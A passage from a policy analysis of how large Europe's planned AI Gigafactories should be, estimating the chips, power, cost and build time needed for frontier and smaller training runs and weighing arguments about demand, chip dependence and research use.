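| 2028 | 18 million | 2.3 million | 29,000 |

With fivefold growth, the 2028 run would use 6.25 × 10^28 FLOP and need 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 12 times the capacity of Colossus 2 and five times what Hyperion should have in January 2028. It is also more than the roughly 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A 100,000-chip site would take 50 years to finish the run.

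A public facility could not keep up with that trend even at ten times the planned size. But the result is also a reason to doubt the extrapolation. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% range for the largest single site in April 2028 is only 11 million H100-equivalents. Astra also used little more than a third of the 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP that the trend implied for 2026.

Still, the figure of 18 million does not rule out fivefold growth, because it assumes a run of only 100 days in 16-bit format. Training for 8.6 months would reduce the requirement to 7 million H100-equivalents, and also using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would reduce it to 3.5 million, which would just fit into Hyperion. Together, these changes reduce the number of chips by a factor of 5.2, which offsets about one year of fivefold growth. A developer can make them only once, so the 2029 run would again be far too large for any known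 site.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest training run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends continued. The table has 3.7 million for that year. Longer runs probably also explain part of the difference.

Growth of 2.5 times a year is easier to reconcile with the hardware. It matches the growth in new chip capacity and is close to the growth of the leading AI supercomputers, whose performance doubled every nine months according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). More chips and faster chips contributed about equally, each by a factor of 1.6 a year. If training compute grows 2.5 times a year, the 2028 run would need 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which several companies could plausibly each have at one site. The same run would take more than six years at a site with 100,000 chips.

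The third column leads to a very different conclusion about size. A developer that needs only 10^26 FLOP could train its model in 117 days at a medium Gigafactory on opening day, if it had the whole site. Whether such a model would still be near the frontier in 2028 depends on how fast training methods improve and whether leading developers use those methods in larger runs.

The assumed growth rate affects the estimate far more than number format, utilisation or run length. Each of those changes the result by a factor of two or three, while the three scenarios for 2028 differ by a factor of more than 600.

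### Power

To estimate a cluster's power, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies the number of chips by the power of each chip, then by 1.82 for the processors, network equipment and storage around them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts:

100,000 × 700 watts × 1.82 ≈ 127 megawatts

Cooling and other losses add 20% to 40%, which brings the total to between 153 and 178 megawatts. Two other figures support this estimate. Sieker lists 150 megawatts for the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours and 246 million H100-hours, which works out to 1.26 kilowatts per chip, or 126 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

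Newer chips do more work per watt. The Abilene site has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expected it to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is 120 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents, including cooling. EuroHPC requires a large Gigafactory to have at least 150 megawatts for computing alone. At Abilene's efficiency, that would power 150,000 to 175,000 H100-equivalents, so a site that met the power requirement could run more chips than the minimum.

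Stargate Norway looks like an exception, because Sieker's table lists it at 230 megawatts for 100,000 H100-equivalents. But the 100,000 may well be a count of newer chips, each equivalent to several H100s.

### Capital cost and running cost

Epoch AI now estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, down from $44 billion in November 2025. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and grid connection for the other $12 billion. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which needs 127 megawatts, costs $4.8 billion. Newer chips could lower the cost. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a cost of $32 billion for the Abilene site, or about $3.2 billion per 100,000 H100-equivalents. A consortium that installs efficient chips may therefore get more than the minimum capacity for the €4 billion to €5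 billion that EuroHPC expects a Gigafactory to cost.

The hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete, so the annual cost matters as much as the purchase price. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of owning and running a US data centre, with capital costs spread over the equipment's life. The earlier version of its model estimated $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt site with H100s. At that rate, 100,000 H100s cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $1.57 per chip-hour if no chip is ever idle. A 100-day run on all 100,000 chips would cost about $380 million and provide 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

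The newer version, for a one-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips, comes to $8.5 million per megawatt. Its assumptions imply that electricity makes up only about 7% of this, at a US price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity cost twice as much at a European site, the total cost would rise by about 7%. The lifetime of the servers and networks matters much more. The annual cost of the one-gigawatt site is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

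### Build time

xAI built Colossus in 122 days and then took another 92 days to double it to 200,000 chips, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. The company had been told to expect 24 months. Colossus is not a typical case, partly because xAI did not wait for enough grid power. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* page notes that the site relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply so much hardware.

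According to Epoch AI, larger US sites have taken, or are projected to take, between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction, so these times exclude the search for a site and negotiations over financing.

A large Gigafactory may take two and a half years from contract to full size. In that time, the compute used in the largest training run would grow tenfold if it increased 2.5 times a year, and 56-fold if it increased 5 times a year. At Colossus's pace, the same construction would take four months, and compute would grow by a factor of only 1.4 or 1.7 at those rates. A slow project must therefore be designed much larger to serve the same purpose when it opens.

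### Experiments take more compute than the final run

The formula covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer has to work out which methods and data to use. It trains small models to see how results change with size, generates synthetic data, tests ideas that mostly fail, and trains some models that it never releases. A mistake in the final run is expensive, so the developer has good reason to settle as much as possible beforehand.

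Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development spending on compute went to final training runs. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending figures from documents the companies published before listing on the stock market. They estimated the training compute of the released models and converted it to dollars using ranges for utilisation and the hourly price of a chip.

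| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

The three companies differ greatly in size, but final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the spending at each. The exact shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share would be about 12%.

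The shares refer to spending. Experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final runs, so the final runs would make up a larger share of total operations. Spending is the better measure for sizing a cluster, because a chip that sits idle between experiments is still unavailable to anyone else.

The next table uses these shares to estimate how many H100s a developer would need year-round if it did one final training run a year and all its research on the same cluster.

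| Final run (FLOP) | H100s for the run alone, 100 days | H100s all year, final run 22.6% of R&D | H100s all year, final run 9.6% of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3,500 | 8,300 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 35,000 | 83,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | 177,000 | 417,000 |
| 9.4 × 10^26 | 275,000 | 333,000 | 785,000 |

The increase over the second column is smaller than the multiples of 4 to 10 because the final run uses the cluster for only 100 days, and the developer can use the same chips for experiments during the rest of the year.

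These figures lower the estimate of what a 100,000-chip site can do. On paper, it could perform 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year, more than Astra's total. If one developer used the site for all its research, between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^26 operations would remain for final runs. Such a site could therefore support a developer that trains one model a year at or somewhat above 10^26 FLOP, but not one that trains models with as much compute as Grok 4.

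A developer that also serves customers needs more again. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 divides roughly evenly between research and development on one side and inference on the other. The same analysis estimates how much compute each of the leading developers had for all purposes at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
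|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP requires 29,000 H100s. Anthropic's total was about 40 times that number, although most of its models in the following year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A low figure for training compute is therefore not evidence that a company could have developed the model on a small cluster.

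A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments. It can read published research, train on the output of better models, or learn from a competitor's success that an approach works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai also trails the leaders, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive, so a European developer that planned to run fewer experiments by following others would be relying on an effect not yet well measured.

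## Should Europe size its public computing to the frontier?

The European Commission wants public support to produce sites that can train the largest AI models. Critics doubt that enough European developers would use such sites, and some think the money would do more good elsewhere. The amount of hardware needed depends heavily on the target. A training run at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold takes about 2,900 H100-equivalents for 100 days, while matching the largest run of autumn 2028 could take 1.7 million or more.

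### The case for large sites

The European Commission regards the shortage of large-scale computing as "a major bottleneck" for Europe's competitiveness. Virkkunen argues that Europe has the people it needs, but she told CNBC that limited access to computing had held back development. According to Tom's Hardware, Europe has 30% more AI researchers per capita than the US. When the call for Gigafactories opened, Virkkunen described access to their "raw scale of computing power" as a "strategic necessity" (Quartz, 2026).

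The other main argument is autonomy. If hospitals, power grids and tax authorities rely on AI that runs on foreign-controlled computers, another country could switch it off or raise the price, according to *The EU's sovereign AI plans*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank CEPS. In Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier similarly said that European industry wants "sovereign compute" where EU law fully protects its data.

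Competing in frontier models requires very large training runs, but autonomy mostly doesn't. A hospital, for example, needs enough chips to run a model, but it can use one that someone else trained and published. Autonomy is therefore a reason to have computing power in Europe, but it gives little reason to prefer a particular size for a single site.

### Who would use them?

The most detailed criticism comes from Sieker, in a policy brief for the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Sieker argues that the Commission focuses too much on building computing capacity and too little on who will use it. Sieker counts 36 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by October 2025. US companies trained 28 of them, and Mistral's two were the only European ones.

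Besides a lack of compute, Sieker blames a lack of talent and tighter legal limits on training data. In 2022, 57% of leading AI researchers were in the US, and 16% were in the UK, France and Germany combined. Sieker's source counts only people who published at a leading conference, so these figures don't necessarily contradict Virkkunen's, though they seem to. Europe may well have many AI researchers but few of the kind who build frontier models.

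In the private sector, the customer usually comes before the building. Sieker mapped existing and planned clusters of more than 30,000 chips in the US and Europe and found that companies meet their needs in three ways:

- xAI, Google and Meta build sites for their own models.
- OpenAI and Anthropic act as anchor customers, committing to use most or all of a site that another company builds.
- Other users, and sometimes the leading developers too, rent capacity from large cloud companies or from "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips.

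A Gigafactory for frontier training would need an anchor customer. Mistral is the only obvious European candidate, but it is already building elsewhere. Techzine reports that Mistral announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden in February 2026 and raised hundreds of millions for a site near Paris in March.

The 77 proposals that the Commission received in 2025 are weak evidence of demand, because they came from groups that wanted to build Gigafactories. By June 2026, delays, funding gaps and changing terms had cut the number of interested companies from 70 to about 10, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. *The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026) describes an expert roundtable where participants saw no convincing business case, and one questioned whether European start-ups even want to develop foundation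 models.

Some critics would rather spend the money on getting companies to use AI. Mobile Europe quotes the analyst Bologa, who notes that only 13% of European companies say AI is core to their business, compared with 49% in the US and 83% in China. Bologa expects European suppliers to follow if more Europeans use AI.

The plan's defenders can reply that a Gigafactory can be useful without a frontier developer. EuroHPC JU defines the sites as facilities for the whole life of a model, including large-scale inference, and many smaller customers could fine-tune and run models there. Sieker considers this "multi-client" approach the better fit for Europe.

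Serving mainly small customers would probably keep the chips busier, but it weakens the case for very large sites. Inference can run at several locations, so such a site has little need for the 75,000 H100-equivalents that EuroHPC requires in one place.

Such a site would also compete with neoclouds, which are often cheaper. Some of them, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a Gigafactory could not rely on its European ownership to attract customers. Sieker lists three French sites that the provider Sesterce has planned for 2027 and 2028, with 700,000 H100-equivalents in total. That is more than the combined minimum for all seven Gigafactories, although many such projects have only been announced. Sieker recommends that Gigafactories compete on services such as training for new users, ready-made software and technical support.

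### Who carries the risk?

Private partners cover most of the cost, and the public sector pays only for the computing time it receives. If a site turned out to be too large, the consortium would therefore bear most of the loss, and taxpayers would lose much less than might be expected from the programme's total of about €30 billion.

The same arrangement limits what the public gets. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou describe the EU as a "minority tenant" because the private partners will have most of the access and most of the influence over how the site operates. They want public institutions to decide first which uses of AI serve the public interest, and then to make access to the computing power depend on that.

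A consortium also has to fill the rest of its site, and large American cloud companies are the customers most able to do that. A Gigafactory could be fully booked and profitable without training any European frontier models. Open Future adds that building ahead of demand influences what Europeans develop. If public money pays for very large clusters, companies and researchers have more reason to work on models that need them.

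### American chips that age quickly

Eighteen members of the European Parliament warned the Commission about depending on a single chip supplier, Nvidia. Techzine reports that Regnier declined to address their concerns directly. The Commission's letters of intent with AMD and Qualcomm could reduce that dependence, but those companies are American too.

Europe would depend on American suppliers for more than chips. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* points out that the "sovereign" data centres Nvidia's chief executive promoted on a tour of European capitals would also rely on Nvidia's software and on cloud partners certified by Nvidia, all under American control. A Gigafactory that used the same products would be just as dependent. If the US restricted exports, a European site could probably keep running the chips it had already installed but would struggle to replace or add to them. European ownership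 of the site would still protect data and guarantee access for a few years. Matching the frontier would increase Europe's dependence because it requires a constant supply of the newest chips.

The Gigafactories will open in 2028 at the earliest, and participants at the Amsterdam roundtable warned that hardware procured for them could be out of date by then. The tender partly addresses this problem by setting the minimum size in H100-equivalents, which lets consortia choose their chips late.

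The public side is less well protected against falling prices. EuroHPC JU requires the price per unit of performance in the expansion phase to be no higher than in the original bid. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar range from about 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold, so two years after the bid the hardware for the same performance could cost roughly 40% to 55% less. The operator could still charge the original price under this rule.

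Critics also point to the shift from training to inference. Techzine notes that companies increasingly use different chips for each, so a site designed for large training runs may be an expensive place to run finished models. This objection applies less to the Gigafactories in the call than to a specialised training site, because 40% to 50% of the Gigafactories' public computing time initially goes to ready-made services such as hosted models.

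### Four ways to choose the size

EuroHPC JU based the minimum size on Europe's existing machines, but it could have based it on the sites' intended purpose. The table applies four rules based on purpose to a site opening in autumn 2028. It assumes 100-day training runs in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation and the Abilene site's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

| Rule | Target run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Approximate cost | When the site becomes too small |
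|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the largest run | 5.9 × 10^27 to 2.4 × 10^28 | 1.7 to 6.9 million | $55 to $220 billion | After 7 months to a year |
| Stay two years behind it | 9.4 × 10^26 | 275,000 | $9 billion | After 7 months to a year |
| Train at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 2,900 | $90 million | Never, unless the target changes |
| Meet measured demand | None | Depends on customers | Depends on customers | When bookings exceed capacity |

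The two ends of each range correspond to the compute used in the largest training run growing 2.5-fold and 5-fold a year, starting from GPT-6 Astra. The chip numbers cover only the final training run. A developer that also does its research on the site would need 1.2 to 2.9 times as many chips.

The last column is based on the longest worthwhile run. A developer who extends a 100-day run to that limit, about 8.6 months, gets 2.6 times as much compute. That gain covers seven months of growth if the target grows fivefold a year, or about a year if it grows 2.5-fold. The planned expansion of a large Gigafactory, from 40,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, would offset only one year of growth at the slower rate.

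A single Gigafactory could not match the largest training run. Even at the low estimate, the compute would cost more than the whole programme, and the site would need major upgrades every year. The planner would also have to guess the target, because the projection depends on which model it starts from. Starting from Grok 4 in 2025 instead of Astra raises the range to between 2.3 and 18 million H100-equivalents.

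**Staying two years behind** is more realistic, and the planner can base the target on a training run that has already happened. The estimate of Astra's training compute could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but it is still better than a forecast. A developer with this much compute in 2028 could also use the methods of 2028, so its model should be less than two years behind in capability. But the target moves as fast as the frontier, so this rule requires upgrades as often as the first.

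At least one bidder, the French AION consortium led by the cloud company Scaleway, is planning on this scale. It aims for the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, according to Lockwood, but plans to divide them among several clusters, so one developer might not be able to use them all for pretraining.

The EU could also afford a site of this size if it concentrated its money. The seven Gigafactories will have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion. Together at one site, these could complete a run of Astra's size in 46 days, whereas a single Gigafactory of the minimum size would need at least 275 days. Concentrating the money would be politically difficult, because member states pay at least half of the public share and want facilities at home. CEPA describes bitter infighting even over the locations of the smaller AI Factories.

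**Training at the EU threshold** does not require a Gigafactory. JUPITER, with 24,000 H100-equivalents, could do eight such runs at once if scientists didn't need it for other work. A medium Gigafactory at its opening size could complete 31 such runs in a year, almost as many as the 33 models of that size that Epoch AI had identified worldwide by mid-2025. The operator would not have to upgrade to keep up with the frontier, so it could replace the hardware when it wears out or becomes too expensive to run, perhaps every three to seven years.

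The resulting models would use about 1% as much training compute as Astra, and a smaller share each year. They could still be very useful in particular languages or industries. The AI Act would presume that any of them trained with more than 10^25 FLOP posed systemic risk.

**Meeting measured demand** is closest to Sieker's recommendation that every bid include projected workloads and evidence of commitments from users. But demand for AI is hard to predict. Suppose ten million public employees each process 10,000 tokens a day with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At 10% utilisation, this would take about 2,300 H100s, and more at busy times. If each employee instead used AI agents that process a million tokens a day, it would take about 230,000.

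Demand also depends on the current supply. A start-up that can't get enough chips may never plan a large model, so a survey would miss that potential demand. This is the best argument for building somewhat ahead of demand, but it doesn't show how far ahead. Building in stages reduces the risk, and the call partly allows this by letting sites open small and expand later. However, expansion depends on the EU budget and a binding plan, and EuroHPC does not make it conditional on how heavily customers use the first phase.

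### What smaller clusters can do for research

Researchers have developed many important methods with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in each original paper's experiments. Barnett wanted to find out whether limits on compute would slow AI progress, but the results also show what a small public cluster could contribute.

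About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. All the experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in 28 hours at 40% utilisation. A quarter needed almost no computation in total, because they made existing calculations more efficient without changing the result. Some still needed many chips for short tests. ZeRO, for example, a method for dividing a model's training among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

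The hardware used for a typical innovation has grown 2.1-fold a year, and the number of operations has grown 2.5-fold. If this continues, the median project in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s for about a month, or 10^24 FLOP. The public share of a large Gigafactory in its first phase could provide the equivalent of about 2,200 H100s for development, which would be enough for two such projects at a time, or about 27 a year.

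A research cluster would therefore need upgrades too. If the trend held, the median project would need 45,000 H100s five years later, with a range of about 6,000 to 160,000 because of the uncertainty in Barnett's growth rate.

The study also leaves out much of the compute that research requires. It covers only published successes, so it excludes failed experiments, and it mostly excludes later tests of whether a method still helps at a larger scale. It does not cover post-training or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The missing large-scale tests matter most here, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements help large models more than small ones.

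Public researchers would thus benefit most from steady access to a few thousand chips and occasional access to a much larger cluster. A month on 25,000 H100s provides about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to test a method at a scale above the EU's threshold. The call provides for such undivided blocks of computing time only on a best-efforts basis. For research, a guarantee of one or two blocks a year could be more useful than a larger site.

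### What evidence would favour each rule?

The first useful evidence should arrive with the bids. Open Future notes that consortia must demonstrate customer interest, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. If a European developer committed its own money to tens of thousands of chips for several years, that would be a strong reason to build at least one site that stays a fixed distance behind the frontier. Letters of intent are much weaker evidence, because they usually cost the customer nothing. If most firm contracts come from American cloud companies, the sites may be commercially sound, but the contracts won't show that Europe needs public money for frontier training.

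EuroHPC could also publish how many chips AI Factory users request, how long they wait and how many requests it turns down. Long queues for jobs of a few hundred chips would favour adding capacity of the current kind, while repeated requests for a whole machine would favour larger sites. If European neoclouds have idle chips at falling prices, the EU could rent those chips and postpone some construction.

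How much scale matters at the frontier is harder to settle. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which suggests that a developer with excellent methods can compete without the largest runs. If other leading companies disclosed similar figures, sizing public computing for runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would look much more attractive. But Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents for all its work, including research and serving customers, so Europe would also need to know how much experimentation those models required. If Astra's successors can do things that smaller models can't match within a year or two, staying a fixed distance from the frontier becomes more valuable.

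Matching the largest training run would need much stronger evidence, including evidence of a European developer able to spend tens of billions of euros, a secure supply of new chips and funding for yearly upgrades. CEPS (2025) recommends that Europe give up any ambition to lead in artificial general intelligence, buy chips from several suppliers and first decide which AI capabilities it needs. EuroHPC could also use that decision to choose which workloads to measure.
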